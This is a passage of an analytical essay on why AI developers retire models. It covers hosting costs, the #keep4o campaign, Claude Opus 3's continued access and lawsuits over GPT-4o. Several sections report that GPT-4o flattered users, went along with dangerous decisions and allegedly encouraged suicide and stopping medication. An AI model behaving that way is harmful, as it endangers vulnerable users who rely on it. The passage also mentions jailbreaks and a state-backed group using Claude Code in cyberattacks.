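Suppose such a foundation maintains twenty models of the example's size. It uses model pooling, keeping four models in the ordinary memory of each of five servers and loading them onto the GPUs when someone requests them. The servers cost $960,000 a year and five engineers at $400,000 each cost $2 million, for a total of about $3 million. Covering that would take about 12,300 subscribers at $20 a month, or an endowment of about $59 million that pays out 5% a year. Halving the price of GPUs would cut the total by only 16%.

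Funding seems easier to get than the developer's consent. A foundation would have to protect weights that a much larger company considers valuable, and it would need an agreement on who is liable if a model harms someone. The developer would risk theft and bad publicity in return for some goodwill. However, a foundation could keep both the weights and the service available after the developer had closed, which the developer can't do. It could also start by only storing the weights, as an escrow agent, and add public access later.

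### Paying a cloud company for dedicated machines

Cloud companies are the most practical hosts for many old models because they already have the weights and the software to run them. Some opponents of retirement ask why Anthropic doesn't let Amazon Bedrock customers prepay for machines that run a retired model. They argue that Amazon can start these machines on demand from a stored software image, with very little work for Anthropic.

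The customer would pay for all the hardware, which would cost $418,000 a year for the example model at Amazon's prepaid rate. A business might pay that to avoid rebuilding a product. A group of individuals could pay less if the cloud company sold the time by the hour. Two hours every evening would cost about $35,000 a year, or $29 a month each for 100 people.

The developer can still refuse to keep serving the model, and the cloud company can't overrule it if their contract lets the developer set the retirement date. Even if the customer paid for every GPU, the developer would still bear some costs, including security fixes and any damage to its reputation. It could add these to the price. If it still refuses a customer willing to pay the full price, the cost of serving is probably not its main reason.

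### Imitations

Users who can't get the weights sometimes try to recreate the model's personality. The organisers of the petition *Open Source GPT-4o* are writing guides for two versions that people can run themselves. The "Light Build" uses a model with 7 billion weights, which takes up 3.5 GB at half a byte per weight and can run on an ordinary laptop. The "Nuclear Build" uses DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model with 671 billion weights (the petition mistakenly says 67 billion). At one byte each, these weights wouldn't fit in the 640 GB of memory on the eight-GPU example server, so very few people could run the model at home.

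The guides rely on giving an open model saved memories and instructions about how to behave. A user could also fine-tune the model on old GPT-4o conversations, although OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to train competing ones. Either way, the user pays for the hardware and needs nobody's permission to keep the result running. But the weights are still those of a different model, and a small one will probably copy GPT-4o's tone better than its knowledge or its ability to follow a long conversation.

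## Which old models stayed available after users asked, and to whom?

Users rarely get an old model back. The two clearest exceptions are GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored to ChatGPT for about six months, and Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic kept in its app after formally retiring it. Both companies limited app access to paying customers, and neither seems to have offered the same terms for any model it has retired since.

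### GPT-4o returned for six months

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, longer than any other except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). That ended on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that many users asked for the old model back during a Reddit question session with Sam Altman. Altman soon agreed to let Plus subscribers keep choosing GPT-4o, and it was back within days. He wrote that OpenAI would watch how much people used old models before deciding how long to offer them.

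User pressure was almost certainly the deciding factor in GPT-4o's return, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the model. The company restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI later gave two reasons for the reversal. Some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. To address the second concern, OpenAI adjusted its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, when it announced GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT, it argued that these improvements were now in place.

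Many users disagreed, and a recent admission by Altman gave them some support. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports that he said GPT-5.2 wrote less well than it should, because the company had concentrated on coding, reasoning and mathematics. People who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again, since OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

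The first reversal had also led users to expect another. "We brought 4o back last time," one of them wrote on Reddit, in a post that TechRadar quoted. This time OpenAI withdrew the model on 13 February as planned. Only business, enterprise and education customers kept access for another seven weeks, and only in custom GPTs.

OpenAI's announcement also promised no changes in the API "at this time", but this was little help to people who missed the model they had talked to in ChatGPT. The API offered that version as chatgpt-4o-latest. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers in November 2025 that it would end on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. In March 2025, OpenAI had said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated version, whose behaviour stays fixed. Wu found that it never did, and the newest dated GPT-4o is from November 2024.

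OpenAI is now retiring the dated versions too. It gave six months' notice for the oldest, from May 2024, and scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026. The other two, from August and November 2024, are scheduled to shut down on 14 January 2027 after three months' notice. A user complained in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that this was less than the required notice, but the thread had no replies when the forum listed it. A plea in the same list to keep two old text-to-speech models, because "familiar voices matter", had three replies.

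### How many people campaigned?

The main petition to keep GPT-4o began in April 2025, before OpenAI first removed the model. It passed 20,000 signatures after the January 2026 announcement and had 23,930 by October 2026. Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model*, citing TechCrunch, describes an invite-only Reddit community of thousands of the model's admirers. On 28 February 2026, two weeks after the removal, just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. QbitAI reports that they brought hundreds of paper cranes and put up messages from users about how the model had helped them.

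Wu collected every original X post from August 2025 to March 2026 that used the hashtag #keep4o and was still public. The 61,846 posts, in 38 languages, came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February and stayed high for some time afterwards.

Fortune estimated that 100,000 people still used GPT-4o each day. The petition's signatures equal about 24% of that number, the accounts that posted about 6%, and the people at the vigil about 0.03%. These aren't exact shares of daily users, since some signers may have been former users or sympathisers. The percentages drop steeply mostly because signing takes a minute, while attending a vigil may require a flight to San Francisco. None of these figures shows how many people cancelled a subscription. Users posted screenshots of cancellations, which are better evidence than threats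 to cancel, but OpenAI hasn't published a total.

The campaign asked for less as time went on. Its supporters first wanted GPT-4o restored. In September 2025 they objected to ChatGPT passing some emotional conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and defended it as a safety measure. By February 2026 some supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, and by July a coalition was willing to accept a promise not to delete them. QbitAI counts the restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 as the campaign's only success.

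### Why people wanted to keep it

The best-known study of the campaign, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around the first removal and the reversal. Two researchers read all the posts, agreed on ten categories, and marked which applied to each post, with closely matching results.

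About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The two groups overlap, with 6% of posts in both. One user who ran a creative business called the model a partner and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another said their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui on a different model. Well over half the posts fitted none of the ten categories, so the percentages show what people chose to write about in short posts, not the full range of their reasons.

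Lai also examined why private disappointment became public protest. A program searched each post for words about losing a choice and for words about users' rights, such as consent or having a say. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The difference came almost entirely from the most strongly worded posts, which described the change as "forced" or "imposed". There were only 31 of these, and 51.6% of them used the language of rights. Posts about losing a choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

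The study can't show that the loss of choice caused the protest. The two word lists don't share any phrases, but they measure similar ideas, and a person who complains of being forced to do something is likely to mention rights in the same post. The sample is also small, at 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are probably angrier than those who quietly switch models. Still, the result suggests that an optional legacy setting could calm some of the anger even if few people used it, because users would have a choice again.

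Wu's larger study broadly agrees on the reasons. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model at issue, to sort the posts according to written definitions. About 40% gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, and up to two reasons counted for each post:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The way GPT-4o talked and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
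| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about finding an alternative. The most common topic was OpenAI's conduct, including whether it listened to users and explained its decisions. Some of the anger was avoidable. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote publicly in November 2025 that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon.

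### Did only 0.1% of users want GPT-4o?

OpenAI supported its decision with one statistic, that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. The company didn't say which users it was counting. Fortune's estimate of 100,000 people assumes 100 million daily users. The same percentage would mean 800,000 people if OpenAI counted everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week, say 800 million, or 20,000 if it counted only paying subscribers, say 20 million.

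Even the daily count misses people who use GPT-4o regularly but not on that day. If 100,000 people used the model each day, and each used it three days a week, about 233,000 different people used it every week.

The main objection is that most users had no way to choose GPT-4o. As the *Save GPT-4o* petition pointed out, free users couldn't select it, and paying users had to switch back by hand after ChatGPT moved them to a newer model. ABP Live quotes a similar complaint that usage fell only because GPT-5.2 was the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall.

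The paywall alone could greatly lower the share of daily users who chose the model. If one in ten daily users pays, 100,000 people are 0.1% of all daily users but 1% of those who could have chosen it. If one in twenty pays, they are 2%. Both shares are still small, but they are 10 and 20 times OpenAI's figure.

Defaults are harder to correct for, because many people use whatever model appears when they open an app. OpenAI could have measured their effect by making GPT-4o the default for a random group of subscribers and counting how many switched away. The figure is even less reliable because OpenAI had been passing emotional conversations to another model, which made GPT-4o less useful to its most attached users several months before the figure came out.

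OpenAI's usage figure is reasonable evidence about the cost of keeping GPT-4o, because the number of GPUs a model needs depends largely on how many people actually use it. People who wanted to use GPT-4o but couldn't added nothing to that cost. However, the figure also implies that the cost was small, and given these objections, it is weak evidence that almost nobody wanted the model. Altman had said that usage would decide how long old models stayed, but OpenAI also controlled the paywall, the default and the switching, all of which affected usage.

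### Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 stayed available on better terms than GPT-4o. Anthropic announced the model's retirement in June 2025 and retired it on 5 January 2026, but kept it in the app for every paying user, with no end date. Developers can apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic says it intends to approve applications liberally.

Anthropic says it chose Opus 3 because the model was interesting to study and loved by many people inside and outside the company. It describes Opus 3 as its most aligned model at the time of release, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers intended, and praises its honesty, playfulness and emotional sensitivity. The company also wanted to test two ideas from its 2025 commitments: keeping an old model public and acting on preferences a model expresses in its retirement interview.

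In the interview answers Anthropic published, Opus 3 accepted its retirement and expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to post weekly essays by the model for at least three months. Staff review the essays before publication but don't edit them. Generating one essay a week costs very little because it takes only a few minutes of GPU time. Anthropic says it thinks acting on models' preferences is worthwhile, at least when the cost is low.

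User pressure probably played a smaller part in keeping Opus 3 available than it did for GPT-4o. Anthropic mentions users' affection for Opus 3 but no petition or threat to cancel, and its own staff and outside researchers also valued the model. Anthropic might have kept it available even if no user had complained.

Anthropic warned that it wasn't committing to do the same for every model, and Opus 3 seems to be the only one it has kept available so far. Its deprecation page lists seven more models retired from the API since then, including Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, each after about two months' notice. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. The page lists no continued access for any of them, but this isn't conclusive because the special terms for Opus 3 aren't there either. Anthropic announced those terms in a separate post, and no similar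 post seems to exist for the later models. It still has time to make an exception for Opus 4.5.

Other models may be harder to keep available than Opus 3, which was a natural choice for an experiment because it was the first to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. A campaign for Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 would have to persuade Anthropic to make that experiment a regular practice.

### GPT-5.6 and the offer to pay extra

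The most recent dispute began in late November 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December. Users got about a month's notice, twice as much as they had for GPT-4o. On the same day, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 Sol and a second version, Terra, from ChatGPT Work and Codex, its tools for office tasks and programming. OpenAI gave the reason examined earlier, that retiring old models frees computing power for newer ones.

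Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) counted hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6. Many were about the quality of its work. Users complained that the GPT-6 models summarise too much and lose nuance. TechRadar quotes one user who called GPT-5.6 "the last great writing model" and another who considered it the only one usable for cybersecurity research. Other users seemed personally attached to the model, as GPT-4o's supporters had been. ASCII.jp reports that one compared the retirement to losing a friend.

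Some Reddit users also proposed a compromise in which OpenAI would keep a menu for older models and, if necessary, limit their use or charge extra. This is more practical than asking for the model to stay on its existing terms, because it addresses the argument about computing power. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the proposal, and no reports of a reversal had appeared by early December.

GPT-5.6 will probably remain available to developers for a while. Infobae reports that GPT-5.6 Sol will be unavailable in OpenAI's services once the transition ends, but this seems to apply only to ChatGPT and related apps. OpenAI's list of API shutdowns from mid-November doesn't include the model. OpenAI removed its predecessor, GPT-5.5, from the same apps on 14 October but kept it in the API, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. TecAdmin's *GPT-5,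 GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.5 still had no API end date on 1 December.

The API is a reasonable alternative for a security researcher who can write a short program. It suits a novelist less well, because it lacks ChatGPT's saved memories, projects and conversation history. Some of the Reddit users similarly said that moving their documents and settings to another model didn't reproduce the rhythm of working with the old one.

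### Who gets legacy access?

The table compares these arrangements with an OpenAI setting for organisations and an exception at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code.

| Model and service | Who has access | Price | Duration | Notice of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, after its return | Paying subscribers | Included in the plan | August 2025 to 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
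| GPT-4o in custom GPTs | Business, enterprise and education customers | Included in the plan | Until 3 April 2026 | Unclear |
| GPT-4o's dated versions in the API | API customers | By the token | Until 23 October 2026 or 14 January 2027 | Six or three months |
| Older models in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Organisations whose administrator turns them on | Included in the plan, with credits and limits | A "limited transition period" | None stated |
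| Claude Opus 3 in Anthropic's app | Paying subscribers | Included in the plan | No end date | None stated |
| Claude Opus 3 in the API | Approved applicants | Not stated in the announcement | No end date | None stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | Paying subscribers | Included in the plan | Until 23 December 2026 | About a month |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in GitHub Copilot | Individuals on annual plans | Included in the plan | No end date | None stated |

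OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets an administrator turn on older models for the whole workspace. An employee who wants one needs the administrator to enable it. OpenAI presents the setting as a way to finish projects and update custom GPTs before moving to newer models.

Few models have stayed available through the setting for long. A June 2026 copy of the page lists five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although the top of the page says both left ChatGPT in February. AI Tech Connect (2026) reported that two others on the list, GPT-4.5 and o3, were due to leave on 27 June and 26 August. If OpenAI kept to those dates, at least four of the five have left ChatGPT.

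Developers don't always keep access to an old model longer than subscribers do. GPT-4.5, unusually, lasted longer in ChatGPT than in the API. According to OpenAI's deprecation records, it left the API in July 2025, almost a year before its planned removal from ChatGPT. GPT-4o lasted longer in the API.

GitHub announced that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop six models on 1 September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It kept Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on annual plans so that they would still have a Sonnet model. GitHub doesn't mention complaints from users, and the exception seems to come from the subscription commitment. People who had committed to a full year would have had good reason to object if they had lost every Sonnet model partway through.

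Copilot made no such exception for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic plans to keep in its own API until at least February 2027.

### What a paid tier does

Restricting an old model to paying users limits its cost, because most people can no longer use it, and everyone who does use it brings in some revenue. Limiting messages also caps the cost of the heaviest users. This matters under a flat fee, because someone who talks to a model all day pays no more than someone who uses it once a week.

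The earlier estimate for GPT-4o assumed 100,000 people who each received 5,000 tokens a day, at a hardware cost of $1.9 million a year, or about $1.60 a month per person. A limit of 20 answers a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would cap each person at 20,000 tokens a day, which is four times the average and would cost about $6.40 a month.

A $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription covers the newest models, image generation and higher limits as well as old models, so the payment doesn't show how much a subscriber values an old model. The useful number is how many people subscribe only because of the old model. OpenAI could have learned something about this in August 2025, when GPT-4o returned for subscribers only, by counting the free users who upgraded. It could have learned more in February 2026 by comparing cancellations among GPT-4o users with those among similar subscribers who didn't use it. It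 hasn't published either figure.

A surcharge, as the Reddit users proposed for GPT-5.6, would give a much clearer answer, because people would be paying for the old model alone. The table shows the charge needed to cover the example model, with each server costing $192,000 a year and upkeep costing $200,000:

| People who pay the surcharge | Servers | Total cost per year | Surcharge per month |
|---|---|---|---|
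| 100,000 | 10 | $2.12 million | $1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $392,000 | $3.27 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $392,000 | $32.67 |

The charge stays low until the remaining users no longer fill one server, and then rises quickly. These figures leave out spare copies, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.6's size or its number of users, so the real costs could be several times higher. If GPUs were so scarce that each server cost OpenAI $1 million a year in lost sales, as in the earlier invented example, 100,000 people would each have to pay $8.50 a month, which is less than half the price of a Plus subscription.

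To find out how many people would pay, the developer could announce a price and a minimum number of subscribers, then collect pledges during the notice period. It would keep the model only if enough people signed up. Campaigners would have a definite target, and a failed pledge drive would be far better evidence of weak demand than the 0.1% figure.

A surcharge would exclude people who can't afford it, some of whom may rely on the model most. It could also make the company appear to be charging for an emotional attachment that its own product encouraged. A developer might prefer to retire the model and accept a few weeks of complaints, even if the surcharge would cover every cost.

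## What reasons to retire a model remain if cost is set aside?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept selling versions of it through the API for months. The company still had GPUs running the model and staff maintaining it, so the cost of hosting GPT-4o at all can't be the whole reason OpenAI removed it from the app.

The app may still have been the expensive part. The earlier estimate for 100,000 daily users was $1.9 million a year, on top of the cost of the API. If all those users moved to a model that took 60% as much GPU time, OpenAI saved about $770,000 a year, though the actual saving could be several times higher or lower depending on GPT-4o's real size.

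OpenAI also wasn't selling quite the same model in the API, where only the dated versions stayed for long. It was already paying to maintain those and could have put one in ChatGPT, but some fans would have noticed the difference.

Which reason other than cost mattered can't be inferred from the model's longer availability in the API. A company might keep a model in the API after removing it from the app because it is worried about harm to consumers, since API customers are mostly businesses and programmers who build their own products and deal with the public themselves. But it might also do this only to shorten the list of models in the app. OpenAI later removed GPT-5.5, a far less controversial model, from the app while keeping it in the API.

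### The legal case against GPT-4o

GPT-4o's critics complain mainly about sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made this much worse. The model praised whatever users said and went along with plainly dangerous decisions, QbitAI reports. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that the answers had been overly supportive and insincere. It could solve that problem without retiring GPT-4o. Campaigners want OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version, which predates the faulty update.

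On 26 August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies the allegations and blames any harm ChatGPT might have caused at least partly on Adam's "misuse" of it.

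Two legal groups filed seven more suits that November. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve cases into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until a trial judge could take over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, describes all the grouped cases as arising from GPT-4o in its *Case Update*.

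The number of cases has kept growing. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge ruled only that the case didn't overlap enough with related state cases, and did not find ChatGPT at fault. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). All eight accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, December 2026). No court seems to have reached a verdict yet.

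### Did the lawsuits lead to the retirement?

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal on 29 January 2026, one day before the hearing on whether to group the cases. A week before the removal, a podcast host told Sam Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the live chat. Altman didn't directly mention the retirement in his reply, but said relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more", according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

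The rest of the timing suggests that safety concerns and lawsuits weren't the reason. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued. It then restored the model and kept it in ChatGPT for more than five months after their suit. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o again, it also removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5, which looks more like a routine clear-out than an emergency. OpenAI didn't mention safety problems or lawsuits among its reasons, though a company being sued has good reason not to call its own product dangerous.

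The lawsuits may better explain why OpenAI didn't give in a second time. It restored GPT-4o in August 2025, before the Raines sued. By February 2026 it faced at least twelve cases, and bringing the model back would have meant knowingly returning a product that families blamed for deaths. OpenAI hasn't given this reason, so it is an inference.

Retiring a model limits claims over its future use, but the company can still be sued over past use. In October 2026, eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that GPT-4o guided her through stopping her epilepsy medication without a doctor's approval, and the suit is ongoing. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, an OpenAI spokesman called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that the company had since discontinued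 the model, which may reassure the public.

Retiring GPT-4o also does not protect OpenAI from claims about its other models. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit over conversations that took place between January and April 2026 and ended two months after GPT-4o had left the app. In the petition to group the first cases, the plaintiffs also objected to ChatGPT's persistent memory, its constant availability and the way it keeps conversations going, all of which OpenAI can offer with any model. The states' suits cover more, including the collection of children's data and the behaviour of autonomous agents.

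### Could OpenAI have made GPT-4o safer?

The newer models have protections that GPT-4o lacked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that the spokesman in the Wan case said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. OpenAI has an interest in saying this while it defends itself in court, and neither article cites an independent comparison.

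A developer can add some protections, such as safety filters, to an old model without changing its weights. A filter with 8 billion weights that read everything passing through the 400-billion-weight example model would add roughly 2% to the computing, plus the cost of testing. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it had introduced age prediction for users under 18 in most markets, so it could have limited GPT-4o to people its system judged to be adults.

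OpenAI introduced a protection of this kind in September 2025, when it began switching sensitive conversations to another model. It could keep GPT-4o for ordinary subjects and pass the riskiest conversations to a model it trusted more. But users who had chosen GPT-4o objected when another model answered, often on the subjects for which they valued GPT-4o most. The switching may also have missed serious cases. If Wan's parents are right, GPT-4o was still advising their daughter about her medication several months after the switching began.

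Other protections require further training, which changes the weights. This is a particular problem for GPT-4o because the qualities its fans value are so close to the ones plaintiffs call defects. The petition lists human-like empathy and the mirroring of users' emotions among the features that allegedly made people dependent. A version without them might be safer, but many fans wouldn't accept it as GPT-4o. OpenAI also tried making its newer models warmer, but many of the same people rejected those too.

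The Raines and Wan's parents both point out that OpenAI already had firm protections against reproducing copyrighted text, and they argue that it could have blocked dangerous conversations just as firmly. If they are right, OpenAI could have made GPT-4o much safer without retiring it. But a program can recognise a copied passage by comparing it with the original, while a conversation may become dangerous gradually over several weeks, with no single message that clearly should be blocked.

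### Are old models easier to misuse?

A developer might retire an old model because it has become too easy to misuse. The model's weights stay fixed while people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

Opponents of retirement reply that serious misuse depends mainly on how capable a model is. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers needed a recent model that could carry out long tasks largely by itself, and an older one would have been much less useful. Opponents also argue that an offensive answer from an old model no longer shocks anyone, because people can download models altered to refuse nothing.

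Both replies work well for cyberattacks and weapons, but less well for the harms alleged against GPT-4o, where the person at risk is usually the user. A model doesn't need to be highly capable to reinforce someone's delusions, and a weaker model may be worse at detecting that something is wrong. The availability of unrestricted models elsewhere also matters less, since someone who became dependent on GPT-4o in an ordinary app might never have looked for one.

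### A shorter menu and less work for staff

OpenAI explained in January 2026 that retiring models "allows us to focus on improving the models most people use today." This is believable, because each new feature in ChatGPT has to work with every model it offers. If the app has ten features, keeping five extra models means fifty more combinations to test.

But the people who wanted GPT-4o were asking OpenAI to keep it as it was, which takes upkeep but no development. OpenAI could also have reduced the testing by offering old models only for plain text conversations, without voice or other tools.

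A long menu of models can confuse users, but a developer can hide its old models behind a setting that is off by default. OpenAI already had such a setting for organisations. Simplicity is therefore a good reason to remove an old model from the main menu, but a weaker reason to withdraw it from people willing to look for it.

### Do developers retire models to move users on?

OpenAI makes new models the default, moves old conversations to them and says it wants more people to use its more capable models. Some users suspect that developers also retire popular old models to increase profits or to avoid unfavorable comparisons with new ones.

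A flat-fee app could plausibly retire a model to increase profit. At the earlier estimate of $1.60 a month per GPT-4o user, moving someone to a model that takes 60% as much GPU time would save OpenAI 64 cents a month. If that user cancelled, OpenAI would lose $20 a month, enough to offset the savings on about 31 other users.

Claude Opus 3 cost 3.75 times as much per token as Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's API, so customers who moved from the older model to the newer one paid less for each token. These prices don't fit the simple explanation that Anthropic retires models to push customers towards more expensive products. Anthropic may earn a higher margin on Opus 5.5, but it hasn't published its costs.

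The states' lawsuits are also hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI profited by retiring GPT-4o. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI wanted to increase engagement and make users dependent. If that was OpenAI's strategy, GPT-4o was one of its most successful products, and retiring it went against the company's commercial interest.

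For now, the claim that developers retire models for profit is only a suspicion. The coordinated cases may produce better evidence, because the plaintiffs expect to examine terabytes of data and question company witnesses under oath. That could reveal internal discussions about why the company kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT as long as it did and why it then removed the model.

### Should adults be free to take the risk?

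In the post announcing GPT-4o's removal, OpenAI also said it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for adults, "grounded in the principle of treating adults like adults." GPT-4o's supporters could fairly ask why this principle didn't extend to their choice of model. Adults may legally drink, smoke and climb mountains, and a developer could explain a model's known risks and ask each user to accept them.

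This argument is strong for the many people who used GPT-4o for writing or company without apparent harm. It is weaker for people who can't judge the risk at the time. Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, and a person in that condition may sincerely agree to a warning without believing that it applies to them. Users also can't accept a risk on behalf of someone else. In the federal case, the man's mother, who had not agreed to any risk, also died.

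A developer could offer an old model to adults with usage limits and regular reminders of the risks, and withdraw access from anyone who seems to be in crisis. This would exclude fewer people than retiring the model entirely. However, the developer would have to decide who is in crisis, which is difficult, and could be sued whenever it missed someone.

### Can losing a model hurt people?

Little research seems to have measured what happens to people's health after they lose a chatbot they depend on. Lai's study found attachment and distress in the first #keep4o posts, but it couldn't track the posters over time or compare them with users who kept the model.

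The available evidence is mostly clinicians' opinions. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy people may be fine after losing a favourite chatbot, but that some of GPT-4o's most attached users could grieve as they would for a friend. She said these users were losing a support system. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. QbitAI, citing Forbes, reports that some autistic users were especially upset because they relied on GPT-4o to sort through their emotions and express themselves.

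Withdrawal could also push some of these people towards something less safe. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a few users were trying to build their own version of GPT-4o through the API. Such a copy probably wouldn't switch sensitive conversations to another model or check users' ages, as ChatGPT does, so the most attached users might be the least protected.

Withdrawing a model may harm its users, but that is a better reason to retire it slowly than to keep it forever. If people become more dependent on a model the longer they use it, each year of delay could make losing it worse. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users fifteen days' notice, but it could have closed the model to new users and lowered the message limit each month. If use fell steadily to zero over six months, the hardware in the earlier example would cost about $480,000. OpenAI could also have randomly chosen who lost access first, then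 surveyed both those users and the ones who still had it, which would have provided some of the missing research.

Legal risk favours withdrawing a model quickly. A family can sue over a running model's output, but a user grieving for a retired model would probably find it much harder to win a case over its removal, especially if the terms of service let the company change its products.

### What changes as serving gets cheaper?

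| Reason to retire a model | Effect of cheaper serving |
|---|---|
| Harm and liability | The same per conversation, but more in total if people use the model more |
| Missing safeguards | Filters get cheaper to run, but retraining still changes the model |
| Serious misuse | Little direct effect; the worry fades as newer models become more capable |
| Menu size and staff time | The same for each model, and more in total if developers release models more often |
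| Moving users to save on GPUs | Shrinks |
| Moving users for other commercial reasons | Little effect |

The risk of lawsuits could easily outweigh the cost of GPUs. Suppose that keeping GPT-4o for 100,000 people led to one extra legal claim a year, costing $10 million in fees and settlement. Each user would then cost $10.10 a month: $8.33 for the claim, $1.60 for hardware and 17 cents for upkeep. Halving the price of GPUs would lower that total by only 8%, compared with 41% for halving the risk of a claim. If the invented figures are anywhere near right, better safeguards would do much more than cheaper inference to make GPT-4o worth keeping.

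## Does cheaper serving make user pressure more or less decisive?

Cheaper serving can make user pressure more or less decisive, depending on how close the developer already is to keeping the model. Pressure may matter less for a model that was almost worth keeping, because the developer may now keep it without a campaign. It may matter more for a model that was much too expensive, because a campaign may now be enough to persuade the developer to keep it.

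### A rule for working out the effect

No developer has published a formula for these decisions. The simplified rule below is invented to show how the factors combine, and its numbers are in arbitrary units of money.

The earlier comparison set the cost of keeping a model (K) against the cost of retiring it (R). The new rule splits K into three parts and narrows R to revenue, so that user pressure has its own letter:

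- *C*, direct cost: the GPUs and the upkeep.
- *O*, opportunity cost: whatever the same GPUs and staff could earn elsewhere, beyond C.
- *H*, expected harm and complexity: lawsuits, misuse and the trouble of offering more models.
- *R*, protected revenue: what the developer would lose by retiring the model if nobody campaigned.
- *P*, user pressure: what a campaign would add to that loss through extra cancellations, bad publicity and staff time.

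The gap between the cost of keeping the model and the revenue it protects is:

G = C + O + H − R

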